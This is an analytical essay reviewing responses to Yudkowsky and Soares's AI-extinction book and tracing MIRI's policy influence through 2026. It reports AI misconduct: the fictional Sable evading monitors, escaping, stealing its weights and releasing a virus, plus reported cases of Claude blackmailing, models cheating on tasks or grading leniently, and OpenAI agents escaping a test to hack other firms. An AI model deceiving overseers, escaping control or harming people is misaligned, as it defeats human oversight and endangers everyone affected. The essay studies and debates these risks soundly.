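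*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in steps. The first is that engineers train a language model instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so nobody can read its weights and tell what it will do. They call such systems "grown, not crafted" and compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will affect its behaviour.

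Yudkowsky and Soares also think that training produces goals. They say that the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, meaning only that it defends its pieces, lays traps and takes advantage of mistakes. They expect any AI trained to succeed at hard tasks to pursue goals in the same way, but they don't think training determines which goals. To explain this, they repeat Soares's older comparison with evolution and add that people's taste for ice cream would have been hard to predict.

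In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described the book's main example, a chatbot called Mink that its makers train to keep users talking. A superintelligent Mink might keep people in cages and make them chat happily all day. Yudkowsky and Soares consider even this outcome unrealistically simple. Mink might prefer artificial chat partners to people, or find some meaningless string of letters more satisfying than any conversation. While it was still weak, it would keep chatting pleasantly because its makers reward that.

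A superintelligence with such aims would have no use for people and could destroy them without hating them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the conflict to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. The middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable, whose makers let it work on hard mathematics problems for 16 hours. While working, it starts to reason in a form that its monitors don't recognise, and it decides to escape. It passes its new aims to the weaker version that the company sells, and copies of that version steal Sable's weights and run it in secret. Sable later releases a virus that feels like a light cold but causes cancer a month afterwards, and people give Sable vast computing power to look for cures. It makes itself superintelligent only at the end of the story, and then disposes of humanity.

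Yudkowsky and Soares think developers would get only one chance to prevent something like this, as Yudkowsky had argued in his 2022 list. Among other comparisons, the book likens the problem to launching space probes, which engineers cannot reach after launch. Adler explained in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that before a craft enters the atmosphere of Mars, its makers have only tested it in approximations of the conditions there. The Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because of something its makers failed to anticipate.

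Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should agree to stop work towards superintelligent AI. Inspectors would monitor any group of chips more powerful than eight of the best chips from 2024. Governments would ban research that makes AI more efficient, and would bomb secret data centres if nothing else worked. They expect the ban to last for decades.

### Who reviewed the book

Buck Shlegeris, who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (Shlegeris, 2025), he recommended the book but rejected its thesis. He called the first two parts the best explanation for the general public of why AI might end up with the wrong goals. He did not want the book's success to send important people to Yudkowsky and Soares for advice. He thought the two knew little about experimental machine learning and "sometimes come across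 as blowhards" to researchers who do it.

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, was disappointed by the book and criticised it on X. Mowshowitz reports in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes agreed with about 90% of the book. Christiano does not seem to have reviewed it, and few current employees of frontier labs appear to have done so publicly. Two MIRI staff members, Rob Bensinger and the alignment researcher Max Harms, wrote long replies to critics.

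Journalists and bloggers close to the field were divided. Alexander and Mowshowitz recommended the book, but Clara Collier, who also worries about superintelligence, did not. In *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine *Asterisk*, she wrote that most people in AI safety had probably entered it because of Yudkowsky in one way or another, but that the organisation he founded had become increasingly isolated. The year before, when Alexander was choosing AI safety grants, he had asked MIRI why he should fund it rather than a group with Harvard graduates or Geoffrey Hinton as its spokesman. MIRI answered "moral clarity", whereas ten years earlier it would probably have talked about mathematics.

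Several well-known scientists endorsed the book, though some of them endorsed little of its argument. Mowshowitz collected their statements in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*. The computer scientist Bart Selman called the book essential reading for researchers and policymakers. Bengio wrote only that exploring such possibilities helps bring out critical risks and questions, which doesn't require accepting the book's conclusion. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said he doubted that AI development was heading for human extinction but thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the book deeply flawed but worth heeding.

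These reviews show which steps of the argument informed readers think are weak, but they are a poor guide to how many researchers hold each opinion. The endorsements come from the book's website, and the reviewers chose to write. Many of the reviewers had argued with Yudkowsky for years, while researchers who find the whole subject silly have little reason to read the book. Nobody appears to have polled a company's researchers about the book. Krakovna polled DeepMind researchers about Yudkowsky's list in 2022, but had only eight respondents.

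Readers can misjudge a reviewer's opinions from the review. Bensinger understood MacAskill to be more or less calling on governments to let companies race to superintelligence. MacAskill replied that he didn't think that, and he rejected most of Bensinger's other guesses about his views. Kendiukhov (2025) warned in *The statement "IABIED" is true* that showing the book's arguments are bad does not show that its title is false.

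### Evolution and training

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack the comparison with evolution in detail. They founded the AI company Mechanize and wrote the essay to answer critics who say their work will destroy the world. They argue that natural selection can act only on genes, which contain far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every number in the network itself. In their view, evolution is therefore more like designing a program that will later train a network, and the result is unsurprisingly hard to predict.

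They think upbringing is a better comparison. A child raised where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably come to think so too. Kraus added that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, check the results and make changes.

Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, thought the argument proved too much. He doubted that a mind's training reveals nothing about what it will want later. Mowshowitz replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had never made so strong a claim. They wrote that training reveals little about what a mind will want in new conditions.

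*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Bensinger, 2025) accepted that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked. But Bensinger said the book used evolution to illustrate how loosely a training target can be connected to what a mind pursues once it is much smarter, not to argue that alignment must fail because evolution failed. He then restated the argument without evolution, saying that training a mind for success leaves it with many inner drives that happen to balance under training conditions, and that today's models show signs of such a mixture. He added that companies patch the faults they notice without finding the causes, so a model that behaves well in English may misbehave when a user switches to Portuguese.

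The critics are right that evolution can't show how badly training will go. But control over every weight doesn't show that it will go well, because networks that work very differently can score equally well in training, as the two reporters in ARC's diamond problem do. The comparison with upbringing is also imperfect, because a child starts with a human brain and a network does not.

The two sides also interpreted the same incidents differently. In their online material, Yudkowsky and Soares listed six kinds of misbehaviour as evidence that AIs have alien drives. The list included Claude's blackmail in Anthropic's experiment, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots that drove users into delusions. Barnett and colleagues answered that all of this behaviour is rare and recognisably human. Collier made a similar point about Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that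 tried to break up a journalist's marriage. She thought Sydney acted like a jealous ex-girlfriend, which was hardly alien, and pointed out that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and very seldom behaved like that.

In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), Harms doubted that anyone knew Sydney's motives or that attributing human motives to it made sense. He also argued that companies had not solved alignment even for current models, which still cheat on programming tasks and encourage delusions.

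Anthropic's later research supports the critics on one of these examples. It suggests that Claude blackmailed people partly because it was acting like an AI in a story, though that is not very reassuring. Barnett and colleagues had argued that anyone willing to create superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be, should also accept a superintelligent AI with similar morals. One reader replied that a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

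### One chance to get it right

Collier thought Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty depended on AI improving very suddenly, which she said they introduce in two sentences and never defend. She argued that if AI improves steadily, people can learn from their failures with weaker systems. She noted that Yudkowsky had once expected AI to go from village idiot to Einstein almost instantly, but it had already spent years in between. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* makes a similar criticism, that Yudkowsky and Soares were trying to speak to mainstream researchers but still sounded as if they expected the sudden takeoff described in MIRI's earlier work.

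Alexander had the same objection to the story of Sable, in which a new technique lets a single AI become much smarter by using more chips at once, and it turns from safe to dangerous in one night. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares should have defended this scenario if they considered it likely, because it was their main disagreement with moderates like him. If they didn't consider it likely, he could not see why they had included it. Bensinger replied that they had modelled the overnight run on o3, an OpenAI model that had recently done much better than its predecessors on a test of abstract reasoning.

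Barnett and colleagues argued that there are many stages between harmless and all-powerful, and they expected AI to spend time at these stages, where people can see problems and correct them. Microsoft, for example, would be hard for anyone to shut down, but it can't take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares had answered this kind of objection with an analogy about people who try to enslave young dragons. In the analogy, it hardly matters how slowly the dragons grow, because once grown they will "nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues replied that nobody knows how dragons would behave, but that language models are known to have become much more obedient over several generations.

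Harms denied that the argument needs a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares had deliberately written a story in which the AI cannot improve itself much until it already controls the world. He compared the situation to an asteroid discovered so late that people have only one chance to deflect it, though earlier work on spacecraft would still be useful. On his reading, Yudkowsky thinks current alignment research is insufficient, not irrelevant. Bensinger imagined somebody who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. Eventually the general has enough soldiers to seize power, and his earlier good behaviour is poor evidence of what he will do then.

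Collier conceded in the comments under Harms's essay that she had overstated her point about takeoff. But she still thought that Sable acquired a new ability and a new desire overnight, and that the book's argument that present methods must fail depended on such a sudden change. Another commenter objected that Sable had the same general abilities as before and differed mainly in degree. Collier answered that if Sable was only doing more of what earlier models did, what people had learned from those models should help contain it.

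This was the most productive exchange about the book because it separated two claims. Bensinger's analogy of the general shows that a coup becomes possible at some moment, however slowly the army grows, but not how much anyone could have learned about the general before then. Christiano had made much the same distinction in 2022.

Some critics' objections didn't depend on AI progress being slow. MacAskill's best guess was that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years' worth of progress in one year, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance to a much larger intelligence explosion.

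### The years before superintelligence

Shlegeris was sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built a superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's, but the book's title has no such conditions. To defend the unconditional claim, Yudkowsky and Soares must assume either that the world will hardly change before superintelligence arrives, or that the changes won't help. He thought they believed the second and had said almost nothing to defend it. He pictures the first superintelligence arriving after other powerful AI has been in use for some time, when researchers have much more experience of AIs doing harmful things that nobody intended. He thinks most safety work should exploit the opportunities of that period.

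MacAskill thought the book skipped the most important part, in which people could use AI of roughly human ability to help align a slightly better system, use both to align the next one, and so on. He also suggested that even an AI with the wrong goals might be safe if it were risk-averse and people could make deals with it.

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI could help researchers see what happens inside a network, but they point out that somebody who can see a problem may still be unable to fix it. They say an AI that could work out by itself how to align a superintelligence would already be too clever to trust. Bensinger, partly paraphrasing a colleague, expected an AI with this job to be as stumped as its makers, to lead them nowhere, to be confidently wrong, or to work against them. He asked what result would convince the optimists that their plan was failing, and how early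 they would expect to see it. He also didn't expect deals with an AI to last, because it would have no reason to keep its promises once it could take over, and taking control is sometimes the less risky choice.

Later evidence has weakened part of this reply, since the AI agents in Anthropic's 2026 alignment experiment were not stumped. But their fixes could be tested, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares were thinking of proposals that nobody can check.

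Kraus found the setting of the Sable story implausible. When the story begins, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no serious safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. By late 2026, METR had staff working inside Anthropic, and the European Union had the power to fine AI companies. The story already looks too bleak in this respect, although such testing and regulation might not stop a system like Sable.

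### Whether it would have goals, and whether it would win

Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has argued with Yudkowsky for years, thought the book was missing an important premise. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, she wrote that most intelligent disagreement was about whether people could build something like a much better ChatGPT that answers questions brilliantly without pursuing long-term goals of its own. Karnofsky had made a similar case for tool AI in 2012. But Piper noted that companies are also working hard on agents that can act independently.

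The writer of Changing Lanes' *Book Review* had also complained that the authors never show that a capable AI must want anything. When he republished the review, he mentioned an Anthropic report that might count against this objection. Researchers had asked models to grade transcripts, and the models gave good grades about 74% of the time when they learned that a bad grade would get the transcript's author punished, but only 3% of the time when a good grade would. The models apparently cared about something besides grading accurately, though sparing someone a punishment is very different from planning to take over the world.

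Emmett Shear, who was briefly chief executive of OpenAI in 2023, endorsed the book's warning but disagreed with Yudkowsky about the remedy. He agreed that giving a superintelligence a fixed goal would be extremely dangerous, so he wanted to build one whose goals are stable but can change. He admitted that this was hard to design. Yudkowsky answered that an AI whose preferences could change inconsistently would be in conflict with its own future self and would rewrite itself to prevent the change. He added that he could say formally how the design would fail if Shear could write it down formally.

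Other critics doubted that a hostile AI would win. Marcus thought its victory was possible but not inevitable, and complained that Sable's success required a long series of unlikely events. Mowshowitz replied that Sable tries many plans at once and expects some of them to fail, so stopping one would not make people safe. Collier thought taking over the world might require much more than intelligence. Biologists had told her that the bioengineering in MIRI's scenarios would need many slow real-world experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their online material that a superintelligence would learn far more than people do from existing data, and would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories.

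Piper found this the strongest part of the book. As a parent, she knew how easily an adult defeats a five-year-old's cleverest plan. Her comparison works well for a very large gap in ability, but the biologists' doubts matter more for an AI only somewhat more capable than people. Shlegeris, unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, thinks such systems are a large part of the danger.

### The authors' certainty

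Alexander guessed that MIRI put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 95 to 99%, and Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Nearly all the critics, including several who thought the danger was serious, found this far too confident. Alexander's own estimate was below 25%. MacAskill has put the chance of an AI takeover at between 1 and 10%. Collier said she would have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. Harms wrote that he and some others at MIRI were more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

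Barnett and colleagues went further and called the theory unfalsifiable. They wanted a theory of deep learning that made predictions people could test on systems that come before a hostile superintelligence. They pointed out that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and hardly anyone catches it planning to kill people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a company repeatedly trains its chatbot to be friendly, so its friendliness is little evidence of what is going on inside. Barnett and colleagues thought that reasoning could make anyone look sinister. They argued that a colleague who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They compared Yudkowsky and Soares's method to theology because it involves long chains of abstract reasoning about beings that do not exist.

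MIRI does not seem to have answered this essay directly. Readers who defended the book said that people can have good logical reasons to expect a danger that will appear only in very capable systems. One of them added that when researchers produce dangerous behaviour in an experiment, sceptics dismiss it as artificial.

The charge of unfalsifiability is partly fair. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say what behaviour in present models would count against their theory, and they treat both good and bad behaviour as compatible with it. But the comparison with biscuits assumes what is in dispute. People trust a colleague because they know a lot about what humans are like, and nobody knows as much about an AI trained to seem friendly. The opposite claim, that testing and correcting weaker models will make a superintelligence safe, is just as hard to test before somebody builds one.

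Bensinger thought the critics were asking the wrong side for proof. He argued that nobody would put their family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing, so anyone who believes the risk from AI is that high already has a reason to stop. MacAskill answered that the authors had not argued for a 10% risk, and asked how they could be so sure that nothing except a worldwide ban would make a difference, even with help from AI and extra time.

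### Support for slowing down

Several people who rejected the thesis still wanted companies to slow down, or governments to be able to make them. Piper did not think the authors had proved their case, but she thought that no company should be building superintelligence and that a democratic society had no reason to allow it. Shakeel Hashim, who found the book badly written and short of evidence, agreed in Transformer's *Book Review* that AI development must at some point stop until people know how to make advanced AI safe. Marcus thought that governments should be more concerned and that the short-term benefits of AI might not be worth the long-term risks. Shlegeris wanted developers to show that the chance of extinction was extremely low, though he preferred gradual measures to a ban.

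MacAskill said the option of slowing AI down later would be extremely valuable, and he wanted governments to have more ways to intervene. But he leaned towards thinking that faster development in 2025 was mildly good, partly because society would notice the danger sooner and have more time to respond. He worried that people who accepted the book's message would ignore easier measures or give up hope. He had recently failed to interest a potential donor who could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety, because the donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI and considered that a stupid idea. MacAskill suspected that Yudkowsky's *TIME* article was a large part of the reason.

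Critics and MIRI also disagreed about how drastic the proposed chip restrictions were. Collier reported that mainstream safety organisations thought such policies were unworkable and would wreck the world economy. Harms answered that the suggested threshold, eight of the best chips of 2024, would cost more than $200,000, that hardly anyone keeps such equipment at home, and that people could keep using existing AI. Bensinger added that the threshold was the point at which inspectors would take an interest, not a limit on what anyone could own. The plan would still stop companies from developing more capable general AI, and Harms accepted that the world might miss large economic gains as a result.

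Before MacAskill replied to Bensinger, Shlegeris told Bensinger his understanding of MacAskill's views. Based on this, Bensinger thought MacAskill probably agreed with MIRI on most of what mattered for policy, including that the AI companies were reckless and that the world might need to halt AI development. Shlegeris answered that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to emphasise a much stronger claim, and that reviewers were entitled to respond to it. Bensinger accepted this but wanted critics to stress the points of agreement much more, especially in reviews with large audiences.

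## MIRI's influence since the book, to December 2026

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller, though it cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. MIRI wanted to use the attention to expand, and in December 2025 it opened its first public fundraiser in six years. MIRI (2025) expected to end the year with $10 million and to spend about $8 million in 2026, so it asked for $6 million to bring its reserves to two years of spending. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, promised to match the first $1.6 million.

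About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, nearly a third of it on the last day. With the matching grant, the fundraiser raised $3.4 million, 57% of its target, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, gave $10 million. His gift is some evidence that fear of embarrassing him no longer keeps money away from outspoken groups, though MIRI did not say why he gave it.

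Most of the new work was persuasion. For 2026, MIRI projected spending $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, mostly on governance. It still supported "a small amount" of technical alignment work. It planned to produce less new material and instead to help people who already had audiences and respond more often to the news. MIRI (2026) told its supporters that its communications team had grown from 5 people to 13 by March.

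The enlarged team started AI StopWatch, which publishes news and commentary about AI every day. It covers extinction, but also jobs, robots and privacy. MIRI hopes that people who come for those other subjects will take its long-term warnings more seriously.

MIRI also promoted *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which the director Daniel Roher, who is expecting a child, tries to find out whether AI will turn out all right. It urged supporters to fill cinemas on the opening weekend and said it would consider helping them pay to hire a whole cinema. MIRI's only involvement in making the film was interviews with two of its staff. The filmmakers told MIRI that they sold about 80,000 tickets in ten days, which is a lot for a documentary but equivalent to a very small share of the US population.

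The technical governance team kept some contact with academic research. It had six papers accepted for a workshop on AI governance at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) presented the team's draft treaty as a conference paper. Work like this can earn MIRI a reputation for knowing how to enforce a halt to AI development, which is a different subject from the alignment research it once led.

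### The October 2025 statement and the polls

A month after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Transformer reported in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* that the signatories also included Prince Harry and two former national security officials, Mike Mullen and Susan Rice.

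The organisers put Bengio, Hinton and Russell at the top of the list of signatories. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Bengio said that AI could surpass most people at most mental tasks within a few years, and that scientists first had to work out how to build systems incapable of harming anyone. He did not appeal to MIRI. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz counted 32,214 signatures and reported that Soares had signed despite preferring different wording. The statement calls for something close to what MIRI wants, but MIRI was only one of its thousands of supporters.

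Critics such as Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, complained that the statement did not explain how anyone would carry out a ban. Scott Alexander replied that a public consensus gives people a reason to work out the details. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports this exchange and a poll released at the same time, in which about two in three US adults said that nobody should create superintelligence, at least until somebody proves it safe and controllable. Transformer reported that 30% of Americans think people should never develop superhuman AI.

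People can accept the condition "until it is proven safe" without believing that AI is likely to kill anybody. The larger figure therefore combines people who would never allow superintelligence with people who only want proof of safety first, and it doesn't show how either group formed its opinion. They may have read Yudkowsky, watched Hinton on television, or simply disliked the AI companies. To show that MIRI influenced them, a pollster would have to compare similar people who had and had not encountered its arguments, or survey the same people before and after they encountered them. MIRI mentions a before-and-after survey at a talk Soares gave at Harvard and says the talk "made waves", but people who attend such a talk are not typical voters.

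Some agreement with MIRI's views also predates the 2025 book, so the book cannot have caused it. Soares wrote in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* in September 2026 that a weaker version of his view, a risk of extinction of at least 10%, had "gone mainstream among AI researchers". But a survey by Grace and colleagues had already found in 2024 that researchers put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 15 to 20% on average, with a median of 5 to 10%. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites the survey to show that such fears were never a secret.

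### Senator Sanders and other politicians

MIRI has had direct access to Bernie Sanders, the left-wing Vermont senator, who went further towards its position than any other politician. By March 2026 Yudkowsky and Soares had joined other researchers in briefing him, and a two-minute clip of the meeting spread widely. At the end of April, Sanders held a public forum on the existential threat of AI, where he listed experts' warnings and said the Senate had never seriously discussed the matter.

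On September 3 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to Sanders' office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human mental ability across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The think tank ITIF called the ban "a profound mistake" in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026), arguing that more capable AI could speed up medicine and lower costs for families.

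Sanders did not cite MIRI to make his case. When he announced the bill, he cited what the heads of the AI companies had admitted about losing control, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. In November he cited Hinton, who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. Common Dreams quoted another member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, who asked how many more engineers and scientists at the leading AI companies would have to warn people before Congress acted. Even a politician first persuaded by someone else would have good reason to cite these people, because Hinton has a Nobel Prize and a company that warns about its own product is hard to dismiss as an outsider.

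Representative Brad Sherman is the clearest example of a politician who does cite MIRI. He held up a copy of the book at a congressional hearing in January 2026 and referred to it again in February, when he announced that he was pushing legislation to keep AI controllable. MIRI also says that several members of Congress have told it the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, but this is weaker evidence than Sherman's public references because politicians tend to be polite to people who brief them. In Canada, Bourgon testified before a House of Commons committee in late 2025.

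Other groups competed for the same attention. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI employee Kokotajlo wrote with several colleagues. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that Kokotajlo's group now wanted to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. Miotti says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that his nonprofit, ControlAI, has given its own draft bill to congressional offices of both parties.

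### Warnings from inside the companies

In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world would benefit from being able to slow frontier AI development or halt it for a while. In late July 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI research. They based their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on the companies' belief that they may be close to automating that research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. One signatory added evidence from tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software.

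The letter says much less than MIRI would. MIRI wants development to stop, while the letter asks only for preparation. It also uses the word "pacing" instead of "pause" and does not spell out the threat to human survival. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz praised it partly for these choices, which made it easier to sign. Ball, who had objected to the 2025 statement, signed the letter. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

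Soon after the letter appeared, the public learned that AI agents from OpenAI had broken out of a test and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how the incident turned out in August to be much worse than OpenAI's first account had implied. In early September OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

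On September 8, two days after Sloan's post, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He based this on what he had seen and heard at work. Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%.

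Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within days, according to the L.A. Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026). Yudkowsky proposed naming the day after Coxon. The newspaper noted that Yudkowsky had tried for years, "with little luck", to make people see the urgency.

Amodei then published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying he had grown more worried because of the Hugging Face attack and the prospect that AI would soon improve itself without human help. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed with him. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* was skeptical of the companies, pointing out that predictions of doom also excite investors and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

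Some alignment researchers went further that autumn. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, Irving (2026), who proposed training AI systems by debate, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. In November Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state, and thought an AI takeover might be possible within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz describes Christiano's statement in *Quickly, There's No Time* as one of several reactions to METR's report on Anthropic. Christiano was now asking for something close to what MIRI wants, but he had reached that position through his own reasoning.

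### Did MIRI move anyone?

A few politicians acted after MIRI's book came out and before the incidents of summer 2026, which fits the idea that MIRI exchanged authority over research for influence on politics. Sherman's hearing, the briefing of Sanders and the April forum all took place before the public heard of the Hugging Face attack or of Coxon. MIRI may also have had an indirect effect through Sanders. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun said Sanders had probably done more than anyone to convince the left that the danger was real. But MIRI was only one of the groups that talked to him, and nobody has shown that he would have acted differently without it.

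Public debate changed much more after July, and the people involved attributed this to events. ChinaTalk's hosts discussed why the hack had worked "where years of extinction talk didn't". Sun thought that fear of uncontrolled agents had met existing public anger about data centres, which has little to do with MIRI. Noahpinion was unsure why Coxon succeeded where earlier defectors such as Hinton and Kokotajlo had not, and suggested the hack, a recent mathematical breakthrough by AI, or how much better AI had become. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #185* that people had already begun to admit their fears and that Coxon turned this into an avalanche.

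MIRI's own statements fit this account. That autumn Aaron Scher, of its governance team, wrote one that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf. Scher wrote that MIRI had warned about extinction for more than two decades, but that the danger had become known in the policy world only recently. In another post, MIRI said that the global conversation on AI had begun, and listed Coxon's resignation, the calls from chief executives and employees, and the incidents of rogue AI, all of which came from the companies.

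Counting citations probably underrates MIRI's older influence. Hubinger is a former MIRI employee, and many other researchers entered the field through Yudkowsky's writing. Somebody who learned from Yudkowsky in 2010 to expect AI to resist control may cite an OpenAI incident in 2026 instead of him, because the incident is better evidence. This influence dates from the years when MIRI was a centre of research and recruitment, so it does not show that the turn to advocacy worked. These people also did not simply adopt MIRI's estimate. Hubinger's "above 10%" could be much lower than the estimate of Soares, who told an interviewer in October that he puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*.

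Since the book, MIRI has gained access to politicians, money and a larger audience. It also has a detailed proposal ready for anyone who decides to stop AI development. On November 30, Amodei published a second essay, rejecting a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) answered for Kokotajlo's group that the United States should pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. He named two possible models, his group's plan and one he called Plan S, which appears to be MIRI's draft agreement.

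## How large the shift was, and competing explanations of it

MIRI's budget has roughly quadrupled, from about $2 million in 2016 to a planned $8 million in 2026, but its share of the field's money fell sharply because almost everyone else's budget grew faster.

### Money and people

| Year | MIRI | Compared with | MIRI's figure as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Budget of about $2 million | All AI safety spending, about $6.6 million | About 30% |
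| 2017 | Open Philanthropy grant of $3.75 million | Open Philanthropy's main AI safety grants, about $44 million | About 9% |
| 2026 | Planned research spending of $2.3 million | Coefficient Giving's AI grants, at least $70 million a year | About 3% |

The rows measure different things. The 2017 row covers Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI, OpenAI and university groups. The last row spreads $205 million in Coefficient Giving grants since January 2024 over almost three years, and some of that money funds governance work. No row includes AI companies' 2026 spending on their own safety teams, so the table probably understates how far MIRI's share has fallen.

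Funding mostly reflects who has the power to choose research problems, since researchers tend to work on what somebody will pay for. It is a poor guide to who recruits researchers, because Yudkowsky drew in many of them with free fan fiction.

Headcounts show much the same pattern as budgets. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from the early 2020s, accepted an estimate of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers in the world. The ten researchers MIRI had hoped in 2017 to add within two years would have been one-thirtieth of that total. But the field was itself tiny. The essay guessed that at least 100,000 people worked on AI altogether, and counted about seven on the scalable alignment team at OpenAI, which then had some 400 employees. As late as 2025, one LessWrong reader thought that twenty years of spending on AI safety would total less than the annual budget of CERN,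 the European physics laboratory, which is about €1.2 billion.

Training programmes such as MATS now do much of the recruiting that Yudkowsky's essays used to do. They also pass on their mentors' priorities, because mentors give newcomers problems to work on. Applications to MATS have risen twentyfold, but that measures only interest in entering the field, and some applicants may have come for the salaries or because of ChatGPT.

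### What researchers believe

Surveys track whether people adopt MIRI's forecasts. In August 2020, Clarke and colleagues wrote to 135 researchers at safety and governance organisations, including MIRI, for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), and 75 of them (56%) answered. Their mean estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI was 23%, and the median was 10%. Such a catastrophe would destroy most of the value that humanity's future could have had, but it need not kill everyone.

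Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran another survey the following year. According to *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, he wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI issues, and 44 of them (38%) answered. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), he said he had contacted two groups directly, MIRI's research team and people who had recently left OpenAI. He asked how likely a catastrophe was to result from humanity doing too little technical safety research, and how likely one was to result from AI systems not doing what the people using them intended.

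Bensinger's respondents gave higher probabilities than Clarke's. This puzzled readers, because Clarke's question covered more kinds of catastrophe and should have produced higher answers. Bensinger suggested that some respondents might have been following an online discussion of the subject, or might have known that he worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high. One reader doubted that this could explain such a large difference, and thought worried people might have been more willing to answer.

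The survey is also a weak measure of the gap between MIRI's staff and everyone else. Bensinger coloured each answer by the respondent's employer, distinguishing OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, Open Philanthropy, Bostrom's institute and the Berkeley centre. But people could leave their employer out, and with 44 answers in total, most organisations had only a handful. One reader tried to predict the average for each organisation but decided that the exercise would not mean much.

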